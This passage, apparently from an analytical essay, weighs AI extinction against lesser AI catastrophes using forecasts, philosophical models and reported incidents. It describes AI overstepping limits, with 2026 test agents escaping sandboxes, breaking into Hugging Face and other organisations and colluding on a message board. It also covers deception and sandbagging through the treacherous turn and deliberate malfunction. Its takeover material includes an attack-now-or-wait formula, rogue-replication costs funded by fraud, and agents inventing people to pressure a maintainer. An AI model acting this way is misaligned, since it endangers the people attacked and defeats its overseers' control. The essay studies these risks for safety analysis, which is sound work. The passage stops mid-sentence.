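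Participants last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When a follow-up survey asked participants to assume that it would, the superforecasters who responded raised their median forecast for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The higher numbers are a better starting point for anyone who expects AGI within a decade or two. But without matching figures for lesser catastrophes, they don't show whether extinction would become more or less likely relative to those catastrophes.

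Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

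This is a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to prefer their forecasts of extinction, which also depends on how people would respond and whether any would survive. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no link between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risk.

### Adding future generations

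Now suppose that future people count as much as the living, and that the survivors of a lesser catastrophe recover fully. At roughly today's population, about ten billion people are born each century. Extinction this century would kill eight billion people and prevent all later births.

Someone who cares about the next ten generations or so has reason to rank extinction above all the tournament's lesser catastrophes combined. On the superforecasters' numbers, the lesser catastrophes account for at most 140 million expected deaths, and that assumes each one kills nearly everyone. A 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to 144 million expected lives lost if we also count the people who would have been born over the next three centuries. On the experts' numbers, extinction outweighs the lesser catastrophes once we count about 160 years of births.

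Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, usually have far longer periods in mind. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion more people would live. A 0.38% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 380 billion lives, at least 2,700 times as many as could be lost in lesser catastrophes. Extinction would still count for more if each future life counted for a thousandth of a present one.

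These sums show why the two camps can agree about every probability and still disagree about priorities. They also assume that humanity is certain to get the million years if it survives this century.

### What if the danger never ends?

Thorstad argues that the future is probably worth much less than this if existential risk is as high as many longtermists believe. His simplest model assumes that each century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, written r. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is then

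(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, which Thorstad uses to represent the pessimists, the world is worth four times as much as a single century, compared with nearly a thousand times as much at a risk of 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later risks unchanged. If r is 20%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Surviving the century is worth five centuries, counting the current one, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If r is 2%, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth exactly one century in either case, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

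Thorstad then tries assumptions more favorable to reducing risk. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value when r is 20%, and 50 times that value when r is 0.2%. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century's value if r is 20%. In both cases, a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable, because someone saved from one danger will probably soon die of another.

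His model considerably changes how extinction compares with lesser catastrophes. The tournament's median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. If that risk recurred every century, humanity could expect another 99 centuries after this one, and AI extinction would outweigh lesser AI catastrophes by at least 27 to 1. With a recurring risk of 20%, humanity could expect only four more centuries, and the minimum ratio would fall to 1.3 to 1.

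Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the perils. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If the risk falls to 0.01%, it is worth 160. But if the perils last fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

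Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon and so completely. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting humanity would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect, whereas the pessimists need risk to fall by a much larger factor. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on clean air. Thorstad replies that the gravest risks come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

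Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. Many people who fear AGI also think that an AGI on humanity's side could guard against engineered viruses, nuclear war and hostile AI for as long as it ran. If they are right, the value of surviving the arrival of AGI would include the value of a very long future. Thorstad says the question is too large for his paper, so his result challenges this view but doesn't refute it. Its supporters still have to show that such a guardian is likely and that life under it would be good.

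### Are futures all or nothing?

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi accept that the distant future matters enormously, but they reject Maxipok because it assumes that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They call this assumption Dichotomy, and they think it is false.

Their main example is a choice about world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero but permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Suppose the future without this government is worth 100 if humanity survives. Its expected value is then 99% of 100, or 99. With the government, survival is certain, but the future is worth only 95.

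MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of such a choice into two parts. Its existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a future without the choice. Here that is 1% of 100, or +1. Its trajectory impact is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens, multiplied by the new chance of avoiding one. Here that is −5. A follower of Maxipok considers only the existential impact and so picks the worse option.

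Defenders of Dichotomy could say, as Bostrom has suggested, that any society good enough to survive will eventually reach a future close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another defence is that a free, happy world of a hundred billion people may already be close to the best possible, so that nearly every future with survivors is close to the best. But even if goodness has such a limit, suffering might not, and bad futures could still differ hugely from one another.

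The most interesting defence is that the best use of a star's worth of energy and matter might produce a thousand times as much value as a typical use. Futures that missed the best use would then be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They point out that different groups will probably control different resources, so some might find the best use while others don't. The future could then have any value between the two extremes, depending on how much each group controls. This seems right, and it holds even if the best use is a thousand times as valuable as a typical one.

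Their case also requires decisions made this century to have permanent effects. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by Forethought, the research organisation that published it, explains how AGI could make that possible. An AI system told to enforce a constitution could keep copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so that its goals never drifted. Forethought thinks a permanent arrangement like this is at least as likely this century as extinction. That estimate depends on machines nobody has built, as does much of the case for worrying about extinction.

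Forethought proposes replacing the concept of existential risk with a broader one, "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Most of its examples are about who holds power and which values last. Medium-sized disasters are not on the list, and a pandemic that civilisation fully recovered from would not belong there.

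Even for a longtermist, how much lesser AI catastrophes matter depends heavily on how fully people recover from them. On the superforecasters' numbers, they would matter as much as AI extinction if each permanently removed 22% of the future's value on average. The calculation about people alive today gave the same percentage, because both calculations depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If each catastrophe permanently removed 1%, they would matter about a twentieth as much as extinction, however long the future was. If people recovered fully and the future lasted a million years, these catastrophes would matter less than a two-thousandth as much.

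Maxipok may still be a useful guide for people who cannot calculate the value of the whole future. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* at the Effective Altruism Forum made this point, objecting that the argument does not distinguish a strict principle from a rule of thumb. Bostrom himself called maxipok a rule of thumb. But a rule of thumb can have exceptions, and disasters with lasting political effects are likely to be among them.

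### What present people should be willing to pay

Governments already have a method for weighing deaths against money, and it requires no view about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, counting only disasters that kill at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for the three dangers, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

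They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would lower the risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

1. A disaster that kills five billion of at most nine billion people kills each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
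3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, this falls to $646 billion.

The package is therefore worth buying, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

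The weakest assumption is that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which they defend only as a low threshold that it plausibly meets. Still, the package would break even at about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and on the same cautious assumptions that sum would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI is far less dangerous than Ord does could still accept that the spending would reduce the risk by that much.

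This calculation gives extinction no extra weight. Killing eight billion people is 1.6 times as bad as killing five billion, and smaller disasters count in proportion. Shulman and Thornley note that their pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks like COVID-19. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The same reasoning would apply to AI failures of that size if anyone could estimate their frequency as well as that of pandemics.

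Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. They argue that treating extinction as an overwhelming loss because of the people who would never live would require governments to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as this approach would, and they think longtermists could also persuade the public to fund refuges.

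The greater danger is also not always the one where an extra dollar would do the most good. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, they gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, they gave the most to nuclear weapons in their final answers. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the time.

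### Is extinction a practical target?

A researcher can focus on preventing extinction without taking a side on how much worse it is than a disaster people recover from. Critch and Krueger did so because they wanted a concrete goal that people could broadly agree on.

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but nearly everyone also agrees that an AI disaster killing a hundred million people would be bad. People dispute how much worse extinction would be, and they would need to settle that before putting extinction first. A goal of preventing mass death would attract at least as much support, and it would not depend on anyone's view of future generations.

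A better reason is that extinction is concrete. The tournament's organisers could define it with one number, fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a researcher can ask whether any safety method would still work on a system able to cause that. Existential catastrophe as a whole, which also includes permanent tyranny, has no such test. Medium-sized disasters are more concrete in other ways, because engineers can study past blackouts, insurers can put a price on them, and hospitals can rehearse for them.

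Critch and Krueger also quote a stronger reason, from a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on reducing the risk of extinction. Matheny calls extinction risks market failures, because a person who pays to reduce one gets no noticeable benefit. No customer will pay extra for a product that makes extinction slightly less likely, and nobody would be left to sue the company that caused it. Reducing these risks therefore requires public money and deliberate research, in place of the markets and courts that limit smaller harms. The same holds, to a lesser degree, for a disaster costing $100 trillion, since no company could pay for the damage.

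## Would very capable AI fail at medium scale at all?

Weighing extinction against lesser disasters matters only if AI would cause lesser disasters, and some people who expect AGI think it would cause very few. In this empty-middle model, small accidents happen while AI is weak, and almost nothing worse happens until a system is strong enough to overpower humanity. People then either keep that system under control or suffer an existential catastrophe.

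The full-middle model starts with many AI systems that are good at some things, bad at others, and limited in what they can reach. Some malfunction, and criminals misuse others. Systems with different owners interact in ways nobody planned, and a few systems try to gain power too early and fail. As a result, failures come in every size, and people recover from most of the large ones.

### The treacherous turn

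The best-known reason to expect no medium-sized failures from very capable AI is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a general AI in a closed environment, sees it behave better as it gets smarter, and lets it out. But the AI behaved well only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough it strikes without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

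The turn does not require years of scheming. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might serve him well until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in his brain would make him happier. It would hide the idea only if he could still stop it. Bostrom also describes an AI that expects its makers to shut it down and build a successor with a similar goal. It might malfunction on purpose, and this small failure would give the engineers false confidence in their next design.

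In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky also expects a misaligned AGI to show no sign of its real goals until it is nearly certain to win. He thinks partial success at alignment is unlikely. He would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making it less than certain to kill everyone. After that, he thinks, slightly more effort would bring the chance under 5%. Nobody has tested this engineering claim, which is much stronger than the claim that AI would hide its goals.

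### One try for humanity, and one for the AI

Yudkowsky's central argument is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they can learn from mistakes with weak systems but not from a fatal mistake. This is similar to MIRI's point about trial and error.

In *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) illustrates this with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could fix faults. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact. He also gives the example of France in 1940, where soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again, but the country had only one try at the war as a whole.

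This argument doesn't imply that AI will cause no medium-sized failures, though people sometimes read it that way. Yudkowsky allows that humanity might survive some mistakes with superintelligence. He denies only that this would give people a second chance after a fatal one. Medium-sized failures could be common even if the last failure is irreversible. The claim that there would be few or none comes instead from the treacherous turn argument.

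Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that a critical try may come, but disagree about how much people can learn before it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that people can still learn from failures short of extinction, for instance by catching an AI that tries to take over. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where mistakes do less harm. Sam Marks, an AI researcher quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, expects some systems to try deception before they are good at it. If Marks is right, some medium-sized failures would be failed attempts at deception.

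Another commenter observes that an AI that tries to take over may also get only one try, because people might delete every copy if it failed. Its plan would be new and untested, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, such a plan should often go wrong. One reply is that the winner of a war only has to make fewer mistakes than the loser. That is true, but it favours the AI only once the AI is more competent than its human opponents.

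A simple comparison shows when a system would do better to attack early. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance if it waits, and s the chance that it is still running with the same goals by then. If it cares only about succeeding, it does better to attack now when

p > s × q

Suppose p is 10% and q is 90%. If s is 50%, waiting gives a 45% chance of success, so a good strategist waits. If developers are about to replace the system and s is only 5%, waiting gives 4.5%, so attacking now is the better choice even though it will probably fail. Bostrom's AI does not face this pressure, because its successor would pursue the same goal. The comparison leaves out anything the system could gain by cooperating, and such gains would make a desperate attack less attractive.

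### Which assumptions empty the middle?

Carlsmith calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a decisive strategic advantage, and describes four ways AI could come to have it.

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordinated:** a group of agents could take over if they worked together, and they are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlated:** people would lose power if many agents sought it within a short period, even without a common plan.
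- **Long-term correlated:** the same would happen if many agents sought power over a long period.

With a unilateral advantage, one system's choice decides the outcome, so there may be no medium-sized failures. The other three kinds of advantage require many systems to misbehave, so a few could misbehave and cause a disaster that doesn't spread further. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that escapes in one country and a second agent that escapes in another. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may be overwhelmed if it comes only days later.

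Carlsmith wants to prevent any single AI system from having a unilateral advantage, but he thinks people may need other powerful AI systems to contain the strongest one, and those systems might be able to take over together. He also warns that a takeover attempt by one agent could prompt others to join in, so a failure that began at medium size might grow.

The table sets out the assumptions that favour each model.

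| Assumption | Empty middle | Full middle |
|---|---|---|
| Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Days or weeks | Months or years |
| Number of leading systems | One, far ahead of the rest | Many, with similar abilities |
| Strategic competence | The AI hides its goals and judges its chances well | The AI misjudges its chances or gives itself away |
| Replacement | Successors have the same goals, so the AI can wait | Successors have other goals, so the AI must act soon |
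| Cause of harm | Misaligned AI acting alone | Malfunctions and human misuse as well |

The last row matters most. A faulty program in a power grid can fail at any time because its failure isn't strategic, and a terrorist with an obedient AI system acts when the terrorist is ready. The treacherous turn therefore removes only the medium-scale failures that misaligned AI would otherwise cause.

In Bostrom's story, malfunctions become rarer as AI gets smarter. That may be right for each task, but people also hand over more tasks, and more important ones, as they come to trust AI. If accidents per task fall tenfold while the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, the total number of accidents rises tenfold. Misuse doesn't become rarer in the same way, because a more capable system is also more useful to an attacker.

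Current evidence on AI's strategic competence suggests that medium-sized failures would occur. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's 2026 finding that AI agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest test tasks, often flagrantly. Systems that cheat so openly are not waiting for the right moment. But METR could count only the cheating it noticed, and a system that hid its goals well would not show up in such a study. The finding therefore shows that clumsy systems exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether skilful ones do.

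### Chaos without a single cause

In *Catastrophe through chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research describes what he considers the typical way for AI to go badly wrong. He assumes that superintelligence arrives between six months and three years after AI that transforms the economy. At least three developers stay within six months of one another, and each is afraid to slow down. Their safeguards work well enough to make AI agents useful, but some mistakes get through, cause economic damage and occasionally kill people. The developers compare these deaths to accidents with self-driving cars. Hobbhahn thinks they are right in a narrow sense, since these early systems do more good than harm.

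The agents also scheme in modest ways, such as secretly trying to switch off their safeguards. Developers catch them, but companies keep using them because they are so good at programming. Then every danger grows at once, including misuse, conflict between the United States and China, and rogue AI. An unlucky series of events leads to catastrophe. Hobbhahn says he cannot predict which part will fail first.

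The accidents are the most believable part of Hobbhahn's scenario, because they require only imperfect safeguards and customers who put up with them. The catastrophe is much vaguer. Without knowing its cause, nobody can say whether people would recover, and Hobbhahn leaves open whether anyone would survive. His scenario supports the view that small and medium-sized failures would come before the worst one, but it doesn't show that the worst one wouldn't follow.

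### Rogue copies

METR describes a more specific scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which Longterm Wiki summarises. In it, an AI agent escapes human control, earns money, buys computing power and makes copies of itself while avoiding shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to the copies multiplying until they could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

What rogue agents could afford is a useful check on these numbers. Suppose they earned $200 million a year from online fraud and spent it all on renting computer chips at $2 an hour. Each chip would cost $17,520 a year, so they could rent about 11,400. If each copy needed one chip, a million copies would cost about $17.5 billion a year. Crime alone therefore seems enough to pay for thousands of copies. Running millions would require either much cheaper computing or an income comparable to a large company's,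 which would be harder to hide.

Technical skill is another limit. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks covering the skills an AI would need to replicate on its own. These included obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of a company's computers, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running. None of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly. The tests date from 2025, so they are a better guide to which skills matter than to what current models can do.

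*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes how such a population might behave. About 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026. About 70% of them make money, 20% wage cyberwar, 7% pursue other goals and 3% aim at destruction. The population later grows to about a million, and terrorists begin to develop biological weapons. The constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the world eventually stabilises.

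This scenario clearly includes many medium-sized failures. The percentages are guesses, but the variety behind them is plausible, since different people would release different systems for different purposes. That variety matters because copies that compete for money and hardware would find it harder to take over than copies that share a single goal, though they could still do great damage.

### Narrow systems and incompetent people

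Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI could do serious harm long before AGI. Progress has been uneven, and AI systems outperform people in some fields but do badly in others. If that continues, the first society-wide AI disasters should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. An expert trying to make a new biological weapon would need a model to be good at biology, but not at planning a business or winning an argument.

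Such a system leaves much of the work to people, who need materials, equipment and time, and the police can catch them. That makes disasters rarer, but they can still be large, because an engineered virus could spread to every country after a single release. Sienicki and Sienicki add that limited systems can be hard to control when people use them very widely or connect them to important decisions.

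*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) considers what a slightly superhuman AI could do to a civilisation that responds badly. Most stories of AI takeover instead imagine a brilliant machine defeating a fairly competent civilisation. For example, a government might order a company to turn off its safety filters to help industry, or a company might skip a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs. People might openly help an AI with bad goals, perhaps even to develop a virus, and those who noticed might lack the power to stop them.

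The essay presents these as ways for humanity to lose completely, but a commenter on it makes a good case that many would end before that point. Without rapid self-improvement, an AI would be less able to kill everyone. AI research also depends on chip factories, laboratories and a working internet, which a disaster could destroy while leaving many survivors. In the commenter's example, AI systems become good at hacking but not at writing secure code, and they fill the internet with scams and viruses until people go back to paper. Chip production mostly stops, so AI stops improving.

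Of these scenarios, this one has the best mechanism for producing medium-sized failures, because the disaster itself limits how bad AI can get. The mechanism works only while AI still depends on the things it breaks. A system that understood this dependence would protect the chip factories until it could run them without people, so a treacherous turn would again be possible. The evidence for incompetence is also weaker than it looks. The essay collects embarrassing mistakes by AI companies, and one could find enough of these to fill an essay even if most of the companies' decisions were sensible.

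### How quickly do disasters become rarer?

If failures do come in every size, we need to ask how much of the expected harm comes from each size. Suppose the chance that a disaster kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. A larger a means that disasters become rarer more quickly as they get larger.

Now divide disasters into bands, each ten times as deadly as the one before. Moving up one band multiplies the deaths by 10 and divides the chance by 10^a. Expected deaths therefore change by a factor of

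10 / 10^a = 10^(1−a)

If a is 0.5, each band has about 3.2 times the expected deaths of the band below. If a is 1, every band has the same number. If a is 1.5, each has about 0.32 times as many as the band below. The table sets expected deaths in the lowest band to 1 and continues up to a population of eight billion. The curve continues past that number, so the last row counts everything beyond it as extinction.

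| Deaths | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 32 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 316 | 1 | 0.0032 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 2,700 | 0.9 | 0.0003 |
| Everyone | 4,100 | 0.43 | 0.00005 |

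With an exponent of 0.5, extinction accounts for half of expected deaths, and most of the rest come from disasters that kill over 100 million people. With an exponent of 1, extinction accounts for about 5%. With 1.5, it accounts for less than 0.01%, and about two-thirds of expected deaths come from disasters that kill fewer than a thousand people. These figures count only people alive at the time.

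The empty-middle model does not fit any of the three columns. The chance of a disaster reaching a given size drops quickly among small accidents, then barely changes from a thousand deaths to several billion, because hardly any disaster stops in between. The exponent over that flat stretch is near zero. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates are close to this, with a 13.5% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage and about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. If extinction costs $550 trillion, the chance falls by less than two-thirds while the loss grows 550 times, which gives an exponent of about 0.15. The extinction tournament's forecasts to 2100 imply a steeper curve at the very top of the range, with an exponent of about 0.75 for the superforecasters and 0.6 for the AI experts.

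### Why not borrow an exponent from wars or epidemics?

Researchers have measured tail exponents for older kinds of disaster. They often report the exponent for disasters of exactly a given size, which is one higher than a, so the figures here are values of a, with one subtracted where needed. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) gives about 0.5 for deaths in battle. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) gives about 1.4 for terrorist attacks. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020) gives a value below 1 for epidemics. Expected deaths from wars and epidemics are therefore concentrated in the largest events, and those from terrorism in smaller ones.

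None of these numbers transfers directly to AI, because each reflects what makes that kind of disaster grow or stop. Governments can negotiate an end to a war, terrorists run short of people and weapons, and epidemics slow as more people become immune. AI failures have different limits. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model, one fault could affect them all on the same day, which would make the curve flatter. The curve would be steeper if engineers could withdraw a faulty model everywhere within an hour.

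The records also stop far below extinction. The deadliest war in Clauset's data, the Second World War, killed about 17 million people in battle, so extending his curve to eight billion deaths means going almost 500 times beyond the largest toll in the data. No record could include human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it. The war data also cover nearly two centuries, whereas AI systems change so quickly that next year's failures may follow a different curve from last year's.

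A single exponent may be the wrong description, because AI failures probably come from several processes at once. Suppose malfunctions have an exponent of 1.5 and rogue systems that spread by themselves have an exponent of 0.5. Suppose malfunctions cause 999 of every 1,000 disasters that kill more than 100 people, and rogue systems cause the other one. The two causes would then be equally common among disasters that kill more than 100,000, and rogue systems would cause about 99 in every 100 disasters that kill more than ten million. Someone who studied a thousand AI disasters, most of which had killed a few hundred people, would probably have seen only one or two caused by rogue systems, even though rogue systems cause nearly all the largest ones.

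## How large have AI failures been so far?

There have been far fewer than a thousand AI disasters so far. Since the start of 2025, AI agents have erased a company's data, bought something without being asked and broken into the computers of several organisations. As far as published accounts show, none of these incidents came close to causing a billion dollars in damage or dozens of deaths. Older and simpler AI systems have arguably done more damage, though people and institutions share the blame for most of it.

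### Small accidents

In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator bought an unwanted dozen eggs, which cost a Washington Post columnist about $31 with delivery. A $31 loss scores 10 points on the scale where extinction scores 100.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a production database that held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The user later restored the records. Even if the mistake had cost him a million dollars, it would have scored 41, far below the 62 points where the medium range begins.

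Both accidents happened to ordinary customers, but most of the incidents that companies have disclosed since then happened in tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside its operator's limits. All but one, the deleted database, came from evaluations, training runs and other internal testing rather than normal use. This may be partly because developers keep full logs of their tests and have recently been searching them for such incidents.

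### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software with known flaws. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Tampering could have made the incident much larger, because a corrupted model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

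Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, the agents got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name. Modal told Axios in July that its own platform was not compromised. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

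Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and METR investigated the breach and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models (METR, 2026). OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so independent researchers have checked the attack on Hugging Face, but what is known about the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster the following week comes mainly from OpenAI.

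Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and linked it to the break-in on 20 July. It could have known earlier. According to Axios, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since 12 May, more than two months before OpenAI understood what was happening.

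No estimate of the total cost appears to be public. For comparison, IBM's 2025 survey of data breaches put the average cost at about $4.4 million. At ten times that cost, the breach would score 52, and it would have to cost more than 300 times the average to enter the medium range. OpenAI's costs could be larger than Hugging Face's, since it delayed training runs for its most advanced models, but it has not said how much the delay cost.

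### Three organisations, a government portal and a British test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, models in four runs obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

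The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic identified all of them on 24 July, one day after it began its review. The two organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. Without the review, these incidents would probably have gone unrecorded.

An OpenAI agent also reached an Australian government statistics portal, which press reports linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bouke dates the event to 18 June. OpenAI detected it on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September. The next day, the news site The Record reported growing doubts about claims that the agent had hacked the portal.

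The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, though this was up to three days after the behaviour began. It found no resulting real-world harm.

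| Incident | What it affected | Time to notice and contain | Known cost | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's purchase, February 2025 | One customer | Same day | About $31 | Misalignment or malfunction |
| Deleted database, July 2025 | One company's records, later restored | About a day | None published | Misalignment or malfunction, with too much access |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, two other outside accounts or systems, and an OpenAI research cluster | Days for Hugging Face; eight days for OpenAI | No total published | Misalignment and weak test safeguards |
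| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Three organisations, several hundred database rows, and 15 systems that ran the package | About three months, then a day once the search began | None published | Mostly faulty test set-up, some misalignment |
| Australian portal, June 2026 | One government portal | 54 days to notice | None published | Unclear |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | One software project, its maintainer and other people online | Up to three days, then an hour | No real-world harm found | Misalignment and faulty test set-up |

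The times in the table vary far more than the damage does. Agents were active for days or went unnoticed for months and still did little harm, which suggests that persistence and severity should be measured separately. But the times are only a rough guide to persistence, because most of them measure how long people took to notice, and in several cases the agent had already stopped by then.

### Misalignment or a badly built test?

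None of the 2026 incidents in the table began with a person who wanted to do harm, so misuse does not explain them. OpenAI puts much of the blame on misalignment. Its agents cheated, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Bouke works out how much more often the unsolved tasks came up:

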